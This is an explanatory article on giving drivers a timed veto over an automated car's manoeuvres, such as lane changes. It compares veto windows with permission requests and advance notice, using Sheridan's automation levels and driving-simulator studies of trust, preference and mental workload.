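# Giving drivers a veto over an automated vehicle's actions: control, trust and mental workload

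## What is a veto over an automated car's actions?

An automated car controls its own speed and steering for some or all of a journey, so it needs rules for choosing when to overtake, which lane to use and whether to leave a congested road. Designers can give the person in the driving seat more or less say in these choices. With a veto, the car announces a manoeuvre (a change of path, such as a lane change or a turn), waits a few seconds, and goes ahead unless the person stops it. The idea predates automated cars and comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and from 1970s research on undersea robots.

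### One lane change, five arrangements

Suppose an automated car approaches slower traffic on a motorway at 110 km/h. The next lane looks free. The car can slow down and stay behind the traffic, or change lanes and pass. Its designers could involve the driver in this decision in any of five ways.

| Arrangement | What happens in the car | If the driver does nothing | When the driver can act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
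| Command | The driver taps the indicator stalk and the car steers itself across | The car stays in its lane | Before the manoeuvre |
| Permission request | The display proposes the lane change and waits for a yes | The car stays in its lane | Before the manoeuvre |
| Veto window | The display announces the lane change and counts down six seconds, with a button that cancels it | The car changes lane | Before the manoeuvre, for six seconds |
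| Advance notice | The display makes the same announcement six seconds ahead, with no button | The car changes lane | The car offers no choice beforehand |
| Override only | The car begins to change lane unannounced | The car changes lane | Usually after the manoeuvre has begun, by steering, braking or accelerating |

The last two columns contain the defining features. On a screen, a permission request and a veto window can look almost alike, because both show the driver the plan before the car moves over and both let the driver say no. The difference is that silence counts as refusal under a permission request and as consent under a veto window. A silent driver may agree, may still be deciding, may have missed the chime or may be asleep, and an unpressed button doesn't show which. The designer therefore has to choose which mistake to risk. If the driver is fiddling with the radio, a car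 that needs permission may stay behind a lorry unnecessarily, while one with a veto window may pull out in front of a motorcycle.

The physical difference between the veto window and advance notice may be a single button. A driver who gets only notice can still brace, watch the mirror and get ready to grab the wheel. In a car with ordinary controls, the driver can override the system under all five arrangements, so a driver who misses the veto window usually has a second chance. This second chance is worse than the first because the car may already be halfway across the line, and pulling on the wheel is itself a manoeuvre that other drivers have to react to. After a successful veto, the car is still approaching the queue and now has to brake.

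In aviation, the permission request is called "management by consent" and the veto is called "management by exception". In UN vehicle rules, a "system-initiated manoeuvre" is one that the car starts after notifying the driver, without a command or confirmation from the driver.

### Level 6 of ten

The standard reference point is a scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) for machines that a person directs from a distance. It runs from a human who does everything to a computer that does everything. According to the book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank wanted to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and they never meant the scale as guidance for designers. Later writers mostly reprint a condensed version. In the list below, the quoted words for levels 5, 6 and 7 come from a nine-level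 version in *Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014), which keeps the original numbers for these three levels.

1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. "Computer executes that recommendation when and if the human approves." This is the permission request.
6. "Computer allows a restricted time for human veto prior to automatic execution." This is the veto window.
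7. "Computer chooses a method, executes and necessarily informs the human." The car changes lane and then reports that it has done so.
8. It acts, and reports only if the human asks.
9. It acts, and its own program settles whether the human hears about it.
10. It acts alone and ignores the human.

The wording of level 6 has changed since the original three-page table of 1978. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) quotes that table's description, in which the computer "informs the human in plenty of time to stop it". This implies that the person will have long enough to intervene. The later wording, "a restricted time", requires only that there be a limit, so a half-second window would satisfy it. Neither version specifies a duration. The paper also notes that the older phrase presupposes somebody who is following the computer's activity as it happens, and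 that the scheme of human and computer functions behind the levels doesn't include the act of stopping.

Levels 5 and 6 are easy to confuse, even in published research. *Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019), a driving-simulator experiment on what automated cars should explain to their drivers, describes levels 4, 5 and 6 together as levels at which the automation acts only if the user approves. This is true of level 5 but not level 6. The same mistake affects the paper's predictions, which rest on the benefits of "a restricted veto time before automatic execution". The car in the simulator instead explained what it was about to do and, seven seconds later, asked the driver to approve or disapprove. The experiment therefore tested a permission request and is not evidence about vetoes, where the car acts unless the driver objects.

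Johnson and colleagues report that the scale's original title also limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", so a level describes one action, such as a lane change, rather than a whole car. The same vehicle might slow down for a queue at level 7, change lane at level 6 and ask before leaving the motorway at level 5. Two of the five arrangements in the table above do not properly fit any level. Advance notice tells the driver beforehand but offers no choice, whereas level 7 informs the driver afterwards. The commanded lane change does not fit because the human makes the whole decision and the machine does all the steering.

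Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens dealt with that second difficulty in 2000. They split a task into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action) and proposed that a designer could set the level separately for each. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, illustrates this with the collision-avoidance system in airliners. When the system predicts a mid-air collision, it selects one manoeuvre and announces it to the pilots, who should begin it within five seconds. Inagaki puts both its decision-making and its action at level 4, the latter because the system has no mechanical means of moving the aircraft.

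A lane change can be broken down in the same way. When the driver commands the change, the decision is at level 1 and the steering is automatic. With a veto window, the sensors detect the slow traffic and the free lane, the software predicts how the gap will develop, the decision is at level 6, and the car steers itself once six seconds have passed without a veto. The driver has control over the decision but not over the information it is based on. If the radar has missed a motorcycle, the announcement will be the same as if the lane were empty, and only a driver who looks in the mirror will notice the error.

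### The supervising driver and the passenger

A second scale, easily confused with the first, describes how much of the driving the car does. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels from 0 to 5, and the debate over vetoes mostly concerns three of them. At SAE Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise throughout. At Level 3, the driver may attend to something else but must respond when the car signals. A Level 4 car needs no driver within its operating limits, such as certain roads or weather. A car's SAE level does not constrain its level on the Sheridan and Verplank scale. A Level 2 car and a Level 4 car can both allow six seconds to veto a lane change, but the Level 2 driver should already be watching the road, while people in the Level 4 car may first have to look up and assess the traffic.

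At Level 2 the driver should already be watching the road, and so should have most of the information needed to judge an announced action. Supervising the system still takes effort. *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types* lists the skills drivers need when using automation, including staying attentive despite boredom and fatigue, evaluating the system's computed solutions, and deciding from the context whether to stop the system or let it continue. A veto window sets a deadline for that last decision, but it may also help by showing the driver where and when to look.

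A Level 3 driver may be halfway through an email when the chime sounds. The driver then has six seconds to notice it, look up, find the slow traffic and the free lane, check the mirror, decide and press the button. Sheridan raises the same worry about air traffic controllers who are doing something else when software alerts them to a possible collision. He asks whether they would have time to drop the unrelated task, understand the situation, decide and get a message to the aircraft. He adds that some people take much longer than average to respond, especially under stress.

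At Level 4 the person is a passenger, and safety should not depend on anything they do, so the purpose of a veto is less obvious. A passenger might use it for comfort (someone who gets carsick would rather sit in the queue), to run an errand, or simply because they feel uneasy. It could also do some harm if a nervous passenger keeps cancelling sound manoeuvres. Du and colleagues simulated a Level 4 car and instructed participants never to take over the driving, and none did. Findings from people in that position do not automatically apply to a driver who is responsible for what the car does.

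### Trust, preference and mental workload

Researchers who compare these arrangements usually study how each affects the driver's trust, preference and mental workload. They mostly measure these with questionnaires.

Du and colleagues adopt Lee and See's (2004) definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust is useful when it is calibrated, meaning that it matches what the system can do, so more trust is not always better. Du and colleagues measured trust using seven-point scales for competence, predictability, dependability, responsibility, reliability and faith. At the end of the session, each participant also ranked the four versions of the car from most to least trusted.

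Preference is how much a person likes a given system. Participants rated how well eight descriptions fitted the car, including intelligent, helpful, reliable, dependable and efficient. That list overlaps heavily with the one for trust, and across the experiment the two scores had a correlation of 0.78, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. The paper's own check found that the questionnaires measured separate things, except for preference. Someone can also call a car intelligent without wanting to ride in it, and participants did not have to say in this questionnaire which version they would choose.

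Mental workload is the share of a person's limited attention and effort that a task takes up. Researchers usually measure it with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire with six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and the person's view of their own performance. Du and colleagues scored each scale from 0 to 20 and took the plain average, omitting the full version's step in which respondents weigh the scales against each other in pairs.

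These instruments have known weaknesses, several of which matter when studying a veto. The two measures of trust gave different results. On the seven-point items, participants trusted a car that gave advance notice more than one that sought permission, but the rankings showed no significant difference between the two. Du and colleagues suspect that people asked simply to rank cars by trust have something in mind other than the six words on the form. The correlation between ratings and rankings was only 0.20 in magnitude, partly because everyone's ranks run from one to four regardless of how trusting they are in general.

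The timing of the workload form is another problem. Participants filled it in after a drive of six to eight minutes with three events, so one score covered both a few seconds of hard decisions and several minutes of sitting still. The average over all conditions was 3.5 out of 20, and the form could easily have missed a short spike in workload. A simulator is also an odd place to measure trust as Lee and See define it, because drivers face uncertainty but very little vulnerability. None of these forms measures whether the driver looked at the road before letting the lane change go ahead, or whether stopping it would have been right.

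### What a veto offers and what it costs

The argument for a veto is that it lets drivers stop an action when doing so is easiest, before the car has left its lane, without having to approve every routine manoeuvre. It may also reassure drivers by reducing their uncertainty, because they know what the car is about to do and that they can stop it. Du and colleagues reasoned this way when they predicted that an option to disapprove would produce the highest trust and preference and the lowest anxiety. They also predicted that it would produce the highest workload, because the driver would have to make decisions about the car's actions.

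The two predictions are consistent with each other. To use the six seconds well, a driver has to check the queue, the gap and the mirror each time the car announces a lane change, including the many times when the plan is fine. A driver who would rather not check may let the countdown run, usually without harm. But the veto window then serves only as advance notice, and any reassurance the driver gets from having the button depends on a check they aren't making.

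## Do drivers prefer being asked for approval to being told what the car will do?

In the most direct comparison so far, Du and colleagues put 32 people in a simulated Level 4 car. On most measures, participants trusted and liked the car more when it announced its actions than when it asked permission for them. They heard a reason for each action either way, so being given the choice seems to have added nothing, or even to have put people off. This interpretation depends on some details of the experiment, and it does not apply to a veto, which the experiment did not include.

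### Four drives in a car that needed no driver

The participants, 11 of them women, had an average age of 26.9 and sat in a stationary Nissan Versa with screens in front and behind. The researchers told them that the car could handle any driving situation as well as an average person, that it obeyed all traffic laws, and that they would be unable to take the wheel once the automation was on. Each person took four drives, in an order that varied between participants so that practice or boredom would not favour one version of the car. During each drive the car did three unexpected but reasonable things, such as slowing down, changing lane or taking another route. The versions differed in how the car explained itself:

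- No explanation: the car acted without comment.
- Advance notice: seven seconds before acting, a male voice gave the reason and the action, as in "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down."
- Late explanation: the voice spoke within a second after the action, as in "Roadway obstruction, changed lanes."
- Permission request: the voice gave a reason and asked for approval, as in "Vehicle with hazard lights ahead, slow down?" The participant answered aloud, and if the answer was no, the car did not act.

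Du and colleagues write that the car gave its explanation and then asked for approval seven seconds later, but the wording they list combines the explanation and the request in a single question. They do not say what the car did if participants didn't answer, or how often participants refused. If nobody refused, the experiment compared being told a plan with having to approve it.

The researchers expected that giving drivers the choice would help but also increase their workload. They started from uncertainty reduction theory, which holds that people seek information to make others' behaviour more predictable. They also predicted that any explanation would be better than none, and that early explanations would be better than late ones.

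The table gives the main results as p-values. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the versions had the same effect. Researchers conventionally treat a difference as reliable if its p-value is below .05.

| Measure | Difference across the four versions | Advance notice compared with permission request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust, rated after each drive | p = .008 | Higher with notice, p = .04 |
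| Trust, ranked at the end | p < .001 | No reliable difference, p = .308 |
| Preference | p = .027 | Higher with notice, p = .031 |
| Mental workload | p = .09 | No reliable difference |
| Anxiety | p = .666 | No reliable difference |

Drivers also reported more trust when the car explained its actions in advance than when it gave no explanation (p = .013) or explained afterwards (p = .018). Late explanations had so little effect that Du and colleagues found no reliable difference in trust between the two explanation conditions averaged together and the silent car (p = .482). Lionel Robert, a co-author, told Thomas-Michigan (2019) that explanations after the fact "don't seem to do much".

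Participants ranked the permission request above both the silent car and the late explanation, which Du and colleagues count as partial support for their prediction about control and trust. But participants also ranked advance notice above those two. Hearing the reason early is enough to explain both results, so the rankings provide no evidence that the choice itself increased trust.

The results did not support the workload prediction either. Participants reported somewhat more workload with the permission request, but the four versions did not differ reliably. Scores were close to the bottom of the scale, so there was plenty of room for an increase. Perhaps answering three short questions in six to eight minutes is not much work when there is nothing else to do. Later in the paper, Du and colleagues also credit advance explanations with lowering workload and anxiety, but their tests do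 not support this.

Du and colleagues suggest two reasons why people did not like being asked. Participants may have found it a burden to judge the situation and answer in a limited time, although the workload scores offer little support for this. Or the question may have made the car seem less capable, as if it could not decide what to do on its own. Participants did rate the car that asked as less intelligent than the car that gave notice (p = .041). The second explanation is plausible, but this evidence for it is weak. "Intelligent" was one of eight adjectives on the preference form, and the paper does not report the same comparison for the other seven. Eight independent tests would produce at least one result below .05 by chance about a third of the time.

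### Why the rankings did not match the ratings

Participants rated their trust right after each drive, so anything odd the car had just done could lower the score. At the end, they were asked to rank four short written descriptions by how much they had trusted the vehicle "based on how it provided information". Advance notice and the permission request have a lot in common by that standard.

The description of the permission request also reminded people that their spoken input determined what the vehicle did. Someone may value this control more when reading about it on a list than when a voice asks them whether to slow down.

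Rankings also don't show how strongly participants preferred one car to the other. Suppose 18 participants slightly preferred the car that asked and 14 strongly preferred the car that told. The rankings would be nearly even, but the average ratings would favour telling. Neither measure is obviously better, since rankings are closer to how a buyer would choose a setting from a menu and ratings are closer to the experience of riding in the car afterwards.

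### Different events, and a car that was never wrong

The most serious weakness in the comparison is that the four versions of the car faced different events. Du and colleagues varied the order of the event types, but each version kept its own set of three events. Only one event, a police car approaching from behind with its siren on, occurred in both the version that gave advance notice and the version that asked for permission.

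The wording of the messages in the other events may have favoured advance notice. When the car that gave notice changed its route, it said "Rerouting, traffic reported ahead", which suggests it was well informed. The car that asked for approval said "Unclear lane lines, reroute?", which suggests it had trouble seeing the road. A participant could reasonably rate the second car lower for competence or intelligence even if it had not asked for approval.

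Even the shared event was a poor choice. Drivers generally have a legal duty to make way for an emergency vehicle, and the researchers had just told participants that the car obeyed all traffic laws. A car that then asks whether to pull over for a siren sounds confused, but the same car might have seemed considerate if it had asked about something optional, such as a scenic detour. Testing every version with every event, across different participants, would have kept differences between events from biasing the comparison. Choosing events where a person's opinion matters would have avoided the problem with the siren.

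The car also never made a mistake, so saying no could not protect anyone, and participants had no chance to learn why a veto might be useful. People who had recently seen the car misjudge a gap might feel differently about being asked for approval. They might also trust the car less, with good reason. An experiment with a flawless car can show whether trust rises or falls, but not whether it matches the car's reliability, because more trust is always justified.

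Participants also couldn't take the wheel. They could influence the car only by answering yes or no, so they might have valued that choice more than a driver who could brake would. But they had no responsibility for the outcome, which might have made the choice matter less to them. The experiment can't separate these effects.

Du and colleagues defend their null results with a power calculation. They estimated that 32 participants gave them a 92% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, above the usual target of 80%. That makes a missed medium effect unlikely, but they could easily have missed a small rise in workload. The calculation also seems to apply to the overall test of four versions. When comparing any two versions, 32 people give about a 78% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation (measured on each person's change between drives), and correcting for all six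 pairs cuts this to about 50%.

The workload result does not show that asking is as easy as telling, and the ranking result does not show that people trusted the two cars equally. To show equality, the researchers would have needed to decide in advance how large a difference would matter and then rule out a difference that large. The two results in favour of advance notice are not very strong either, since both p-values are only a little below .05.

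### Early information without any choice

The comparison between early and late explanations is easier to interpret in at least one respect, because neither gave participants a choice. Other experiments have also tested advance information on its own, mostly with people who still did some of the driving.

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, varied what a car told its driver. Sixty-four students drove a 12 km simulated course in a car that braked automatically for sudden hazards, such as debris or a jaywalker. About a second before braking, the car told one group what it was doing ("Car is braking"), another why ("Obstacle ahead") and a third both. A fourth group heard no message. No driver could approve or reject the braking in advance.

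Drivers who heard a reason rated the car higher on a scale combining "intelligent", "helpful", "dominant" and "reliable", with an average of 24.3 against 21.4 for those who did not. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing drove worst, straying over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 for those who also heard the reason. Koo and colleagues suspect that hearing "Car is braking" encouraged people to leave everything to the automation, including the steering, which was still their job.

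They also report that the combined message made drivers feel worst, although drivers drove most safely with it. The finding about feelings is doubtful because the reported figures conflict. They give p < .001 for the effect, but their test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about .02. They also describe higher scores as more positive, yet the group they call least positive has a higher average (15.57) than the group they call most positive (11.75). The evidence for safer driving is limited because only one of the six safety measures, road-edge excursions, showed an effect.

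The finding about feelings, if right, seems inconsistent with the later experiment, in which Du and colleagues' participants liked advance notices that also combined a reason with an action. The circumstances may explain the difference. Taking in both pieces of information is harder for a student who is steering with one second's warning of a jaywalker than for a passenger with seven seconds and no duties.

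Koo, Shin and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding driver responses to voice alerts of autonomous car operations*, tested a voice alert before automatic braking. According to Du and colleagues, the alert lowered drivers' anxiety and raised their alertness, their preference for the car and their sense of control. Drivers felt more in control even though the alert gave them no new power over the brakes, presumably because they knew what was coming. If drivers with a veto button report feeling in control, the announcement may therefore be the reason. A fair test of a veto has to compare it with the same announcement without a button, not just with no announcement at all.

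Du and colleagues found no such drop in anxiety. They suggest the results differed because drivers in the braking experiment were controlling the car themselves, so an unexplained stop interfered with their driving, whereas participants in Du and colleagues' study had no task to interrupt.

Two German driving studies favour spoken notice of what the car will do. Forster, Naujoks and Neukum (2017), in *Increasing anthropomorphism and trust in automated driving functions by adding speech output*, found that people rated an interface higher for trust and usability when it explained the car's coming action aloud. Naujoks, Forster and colleagues (2016), in *Speech improves human-automation cooperation in automated driving*, had 17 drivers experience lane changes and other manoeuvres in a moving simulator. Compared with generic tones, spoken announcements reduced the visual workload that drivers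 reported and interfered less with their other activities, and the drivers clearly favoured them. This second result concerns the form of the notice, so a veto experiment that announces the car's plans with a chime may get worse scores than one that uses speech, whatever people think of the veto.

One experiment in this group found no gain in trust. In 2018 Körber and colleagues gave drivers an explanation after a take-over request, a signal asking the driver to resume manual driving. Participants felt that they understood the system better but did not trust it more. Du and colleagues attribute this to the late timing, which fits their own result. But the explanations in Körber's experiment covered why the car needed help, while those in the other experiments covered what the car was about to do. A driver who learns that the car can't cope with roadworks might have no reason to trust it more.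 Because content differed along with timing, only the comparison within Du and colleagues' own experiment isolates the effect of timing, and even there the traffic events differed.

### Tests since 2019

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the four-way comparison, but explaining early has become standard advice. *Human-Centric explanations for users in automated Vehicles*, a systematic review of 59 articles, recommends explaining before the car acts and concludes that giving reasons works better than describing actions.

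Du and colleagues tested explanations only seven seconds ahead, so their experiment can't show whether four or ten seconds would have been better. In *Timing Matters*, Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues (2025) still describe the best timing as unclear. In their study, 17 people played a simple computer game in which a colour word told them which coins to collect. The players took 2.58 seconds on average to act, and Bairy and colleagues treat this as support for a three-second window predicted by an earlier model. That is at most a starting point for explanations in cars, because the players only had to follow the cue, whereas someone considering a veto has to work out whether the car's plan is wrong. Slower players would also need longer than the average.

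The closest recent test of control is a master's thesis, *Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?* (Avgousti, 2025), in which 36 people rode in a virtual-reality simulation of a car that never needed a driver. On the first drive they had no explanations and no controls. On the second they had two keys, one to make the car more cautious for seven seconds and one to force it to stop or keep going. On the third they had the keys and explanations. Participants ranked both versions with keys above the first drive, and most ranked the third version highest.

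Familiarity, rather than control, could have produced this ranking, because everyone took the drives in the same order. Avgousti measured trust with a questionnaire only after the third drive. The thesis also reports higher trust among participants who liked the keys, but they may have liked the keys because they were happy with the car in general. Most importantly, no drive offered explanations without keys, so the study can't show whether control adds anything once people know what the car is going to do. Du and colleagues had found that it didn't. The keys also let people override the car at any time, rather than giving them a limited window to stop an announced plan.

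The answer may vary with the situation. In a larger online study, *I don't like things where I do not have control* (Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano, 2025), 206 people saw computer-generated pictures of two situations: a car cutting in on a motorway, and an automated car slowing down for no visible reason near a hidden school. Participants chose how much of the driving to take over. Their trust in the two situations was correlated (0.58), but the amount of automation they accepted was not (−0.002). The analysis is preliminary, and the study did not compare asking with telling. Still, if the wish for control depends so much on the situation, averaging preferences across a siren, a reroute and a stopped car could hide the fact that the same person wants a say in the route but no conversation about the siren.

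Other recent work focuses on what cars should tell people and when. *When more is less* (2025) varied how much an in-car agent disclosed and how reliable it was, in an experiment with 48 people in a Level 3 car. *Understanding User Needs in Automated Vehicle Explanations* (2025) is about how people perceive different explanations and how they would improve them, and *When2Talk* (2026) is about when an in-car agent should speak unprompted.

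### From a permission request to a veto

Du and colleagues made their prediction about a veto but tested a permission request. Their result may not hold for a veto, because some of the likely reasons for disliking a permission request do not apply to a veto.

The permission request made participants speak three times per drive just to let a competent car continue. With a veto window, passengers who are content with the car's plan do nothing. Their ride is the same as one with advance notice, except for an unused cancel button, so its scores might be close to those for notice. The car might also seem less incompetent, because "Rerouting in six seconds", with an option to cancel, suggests that it has already chosen a new route, while "Unclear lane lines, reroute?" suggests that it is stuck.

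A veto also has drawbacks. Someone who is unsure can leave a request for approval unanswered, but a veto countdown forces a decision, and the person may worry about having missed the announcement altogether. For a Level 2 driver, who is responsible for what the car does, those few seconds could be more stressful than any request for approval. Du and colleagues studied passengers, who had neither that responsibility nor a deadline for objecting.

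Treating a veto as if it were a permission request could therefore overstate or understate how much drivers like it. They might prefer a veto because they have to do less, or like it less because staying silent now counts as agreeing. To find out, researchers would need to give the same people notice of the car's action, a permission request and a veto for the same events, including some in which the car is wrong. A separate experiment has at least given drivers a real veto, with six seconds to use it.

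## What happens when drivers have a few seconds to stop the car's plan?

In a simulator at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, 40 drivers used a car that would change lane by itself after six seconds unless they stopped it, and 15 of them did. When the car instead asked permission for the same lane change, 36 of the 40 agreed. Drivers also gave the veto version the lowest trust ratings (Muslim, Itoh and colleagues, 2021, *Effects of gender, age, experience, and practice on driver reaction and acceptance*). This is the most direct evidence about a veto over a manoeuvre, although each driver faced the countdown only once.

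### Four ways to meet a traffic jam

The participants, 20 women and 20 men aged 22 to 69, sat in a moving simulator with a steering wheel, pedals and small screens for mirrors. The car was at SAE Level 3, so they didn't have to watch the road. After about five minutes at 60 km/h on a two-lane motorway, the car came up behind a queue crawling along at 20 km/h in the left lane. Traffic in the right lane, which is the passing lane in Japan, was still moving at 60 km/h, with ten seconds between cars. The automated car slowed to match the queue and then did one of four things:

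- Baseline: it showed that traffic was slow and stayed behind the queue.
- Suggestion: it advised the driver to take the wheel and change lane by hand.
- Permission request: it offered to change lane and did so if the driver pressed a button.
- Veto window: it announced a lane change in six seconds and went ahead unless the driver pressed a button.

Every driver tried all four versions, in an order that varied between people, and could take the wheel at any time.

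In *Changing Lanes with Conditional Driving Automation* (Muslim, Abe and colleagues, 2024), the display showed only a slow-traffic alert for the first four seconds, and then the six-second countdown began. A driver who looked up at the first alert had ten seconds to study the traffic, but only six to respond to the announced lane change. The permission request also lasted six seconds, and if the driver didn't answer, the car stayed in its lane.

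The same four designs appear in *Effectiveness and Driver Acceptance of Sharing Decision and Control in Automated Driving* (Muslim, Liang and Itoh, 2020) and *Design and evaluation of cooperative human–machine interface for changing lanes* (Muslim, Kiu Leung and Itoh, 2022). The 2022 paper again involved 40 drivers. The 2021 and 2024 papers agree on the drivers' ages, the split between men and women and most of the counts. All four publications very probably describe a single experiment, so their agreement is not replication.

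### How many drivers used the veto

| Version | Car changed lane | Driver changed lane by hand | Stayed behind the queue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | Not available | 34 | 6 |
| Suggestion | Not available | 37 | 3 |
| Permission request | 36 | 2 | 2 |
| Veto window | 25 | 9 | 6 |

In 2021 Muslim and colleagues wrote that approximately 40% of participants pressed the button to interrupt the lane change, but their table of drivers' first reactions shows that only 9 of the 40 (22.5%) did. Another 6 put their hands on the steering wheel, and 25 did nothing. The figure in the text makes sense only if it also includes the 6 who reached for the wheel, which gives 15 drivers, or 37.5%.

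In 2024 Muslim and colleagues wrote that all 15 pressed the button and that 12 of them took over driving right afterwards. Both accounts could be true if six drivers touched the wheel first and pressed the button a moment later, but neither paper explains this. Both papers report that 15 drivers stopped the car and 25 let it go ahead.

The 2024 text also mistakenly describes nine of the 12 drivers who took over as having changed lane "automatically", while the accompanying table counts them as manual lane changes. The table is almost certainly right, because a later analysis of energy use includes 61 automatic lane changes, the sum of the 36 from the permission request and the 25 from the veto window.

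If so, most of the drivers who stopped the car from changing lane then changed lane themselves. They were willing to leave the queue, but may have wanted to steer or to choose a different gap in the traffic. Only six of the 15 stayed behind the queue, three of them with the automation still on.

Some of them may also have pressed the button by mistake. The experiment seems to have used the same "decision button" for approving a lane change in one version and cancelling it in the other. A driver who had used the button to approve lane changes in an earlier drive could have pressed it to agree, cancelled the manoeuvre and then had to carry it out by hand. Muslim and colleagues explained each version just before the drive, which should have helped, and they report no such mix-ups, but mix-ups would produce the same pattern they found. Separate, clearly labelled buttons for approving and cancelling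 would have removed this doubt.

### Why drivers gave the veto low marks for trust

After all four drives, the researchers reminded participants how each version worked and asked how trustworthy it was. Participants answered by marking a 10 cm line that ran from "not at all" to "absolutely". On average, every version scored above the midpoint, and the veto version scored lowest.

The veto scored reliably lower than the baseline (p < .05) and the suggestion (p < .01). Muslim and colleagues report no reliable difference in trust between the veto and the permission request, and they explicitly found no significant difference in acceptance. Yet the abstract of their 2024 paper states that drivers trusted and accepted the permission request more. The experiment may have missed a real difference, because the reported statistics suggest that the analysis treated each driver's four ratings as coming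 from four different people, which usually makes differences harder to detect. As published, though, the results don't show that drivers trust a car more when it asks permission than when it offers a veto.

When the researchers asked about the low ratings, drivers said it was hard to trust a system that gave them only six seconds to decide while faster vehicles were passing in the next lane. Those vehicles were travelling 40 km/h faster than the automated car, so each gained about 67 metres on it during the countdown, which could close a gap that had looked comfortable in the mirror at the start.

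Drivers had six seconds to respond to either the permission request or the veto countdown. If they ran out of time, the car moved into faster traffic under the veto but stayed in a slow queue under the permission request. With the permission request, drivers could also wait for a car to pass before pressing the button, whereas the veto countdown fixed the moment of the lane change. Drivers who complained about the short time may have been objecting partly to this loss of control over timing. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, found that people's decisions about a car's suggestions came close to the best available when they had more than 3.5 seconds.

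Drivers also had some reason to be wary of the car's lane changes. Muslim and colleagues measured time headway, the time between the front of one car and the front of the next passing the same point. It averaged 0.55 seconds with the veto and 0.47 seconds with the permission request, compared with 1.12 seconds in the baseline drives, where people changed lanes manually. The researchers cite three seconds as the recommended value. At 60 km/h, half a second is only about eight metres from front to front, including the length of a car. Nobody crashed, but if that wariness was reasonable, the 36 approvals are more worrying than the 15 vetoes.

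Participants also rated how much they would want to use each version in the real world, and they preferred the baseline and the suggestion to both versions that could change lane automatically. Muslim and colleagues explain this by saying that drivers of the two preferred versions "did not have to make a critical lane-change decision". That can't be the whole explanation, because 34 drivers in the baseline and 37 with the suggestion decided to change lane and then steered themselves. They avoided having to decide whether to let the car do it. Most drivers are less familiar with judging an automated car's plan to pull out of a slow lane than with pulling out themselves.

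Their 2020 paper reports the same preference, although a different version, the permission request, did best on usability, drivers' engagement and driving performance. The close headways are a reason not to assume that the best performance was also the safest.

No version in the experiment announced the lane change without offering a veto, so the experiment can't show whether people disliked having a veto or disliked a car that changes lane on its own initiative. Drivers given the same announcement without the button might have trusted the car even less. The researchers also didn't measure mental workload, so the idea that the countdown was a burden rests on what drivers said about the time limit. The trust result comes from one question about one encounter with each version, and drivers who had seen the countdown many times might feel differently about it, for better or worse.

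Muslim and colleagues report that trust in the veto varied more across age, gender and experience groups than trust in the other versions did. Younger men who had used automated driving before gave the veto the lowest trust scores. Each of these subgroups had only five people, so one or two unusual drivers could have produced the pattern.

### When silence counts as yes

A default is what happens when people make no choice. Suppose a car proposes the same lane change to 100 drivers, of whom 70 want it, 10 object and 20 haven't noticed the alert or can't decide in time. If the car has to request permission, it changes lane only for the 70 who want it to. If it gives drivers a veto window instead, it also changes lane for the 20 who don't respond, for a total of 90.

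Defaults can also change what people choose. Hock, Babel and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Opt-Out Permission Policies to Maximize the Use of Automated Driving*, describe two reasons for this. Accepting a default takes no effort, which suits people who would rather avoid a decision. People may also take the default as a recommendation and assume that most others choose it. Research on organ donation and retirement plans has found that more people can take part when they have to opt out than when they have to opt in.

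The veto window in the Tsukuba experiment led to fewer automatic lane changes than the permission request (25 instead of 36), whereas on this reasoning it should have led to more. Muslim and colleagues add that the drivers who let the veto countdown run had also approved the lane change when the car asked. So 11 drivers accepted the lane change with the permission request and stopped it with the veto, while nobody did the opposite. If each of those 11 had been equally likely to switch in either direction, a split this lopsided would occur in only about one in a thousand experiments.

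The default effect relies on people not responding, and these drivers had good reason to respond. The researchers had told them to pay attention to the display, and they faced one decision per drive. Only two of them took no action when the car asked for permission. A commuter on a phone call might behave much more like the 20 silent drivers in the example. The result also doesn't show whether the 11 changed their minds about the lane change, objected to its timing or pressed the button by mistake.

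Drivers who let a lane change go ahead without vetoing it were not obviously less careful than those who approved one by pressing a button. With the veto, 6 drivers failed to check the right-hand mirror before the car changed lane (24% of automatic lane changes). With the permission request, 11 pressed the button without checking it (31%). These numbers are too small to show a real difference. Pressing the button showed that a driver had noticed the request, but not that they had examined the road. Everyone who changed lane by hand looked in the mirror for at least two seconds.

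A driver who doesn't veto a lane change hasn't necessarily agreed to it. Four of the 40 participants fell asleep during the automated driving, in test drives of about ten minutes. Muslim and colleagues don't say which versions they were using at the time, so the 25 drivers who let the car change lane may include one who was asleep.

### Automation that switches itself on

Hock and colleagues tested the default effect more directly, hoping to persuade people to use automation more. Participants were driving by hand when the car announced that it would take over the driving in ten seconds unless they refused, so they could veto the switch to automation rather than a manoeuvre.

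The 19 participants, all students at Ulm University in Germany, had an average age of 23 and little experience with driver-assistance systems. Each drove about ten minutes on a rural road, on a motorway and in a city. On each road the automation became available three times, in situations such as a traffic jam, a speed camera or an awkward junction. The researchers divided the participants into three groups:

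- Six had a veto. A bar on the screen filled up over ten seconds, after which the automation switched on. They could also press one button to switch it on at once or another to refuse.
- Seven had an opt-in version with a similar countdown. If they did nothing, they continued driving by hand.
- Six had a plain button for switching the automation on, with no countdown.

| Measure | Veto countdown | Opt-in countdown | Plain button |
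| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the track driven automatically | 89% | 84% | 94% |
| How persuasive the system felt, out of 7 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
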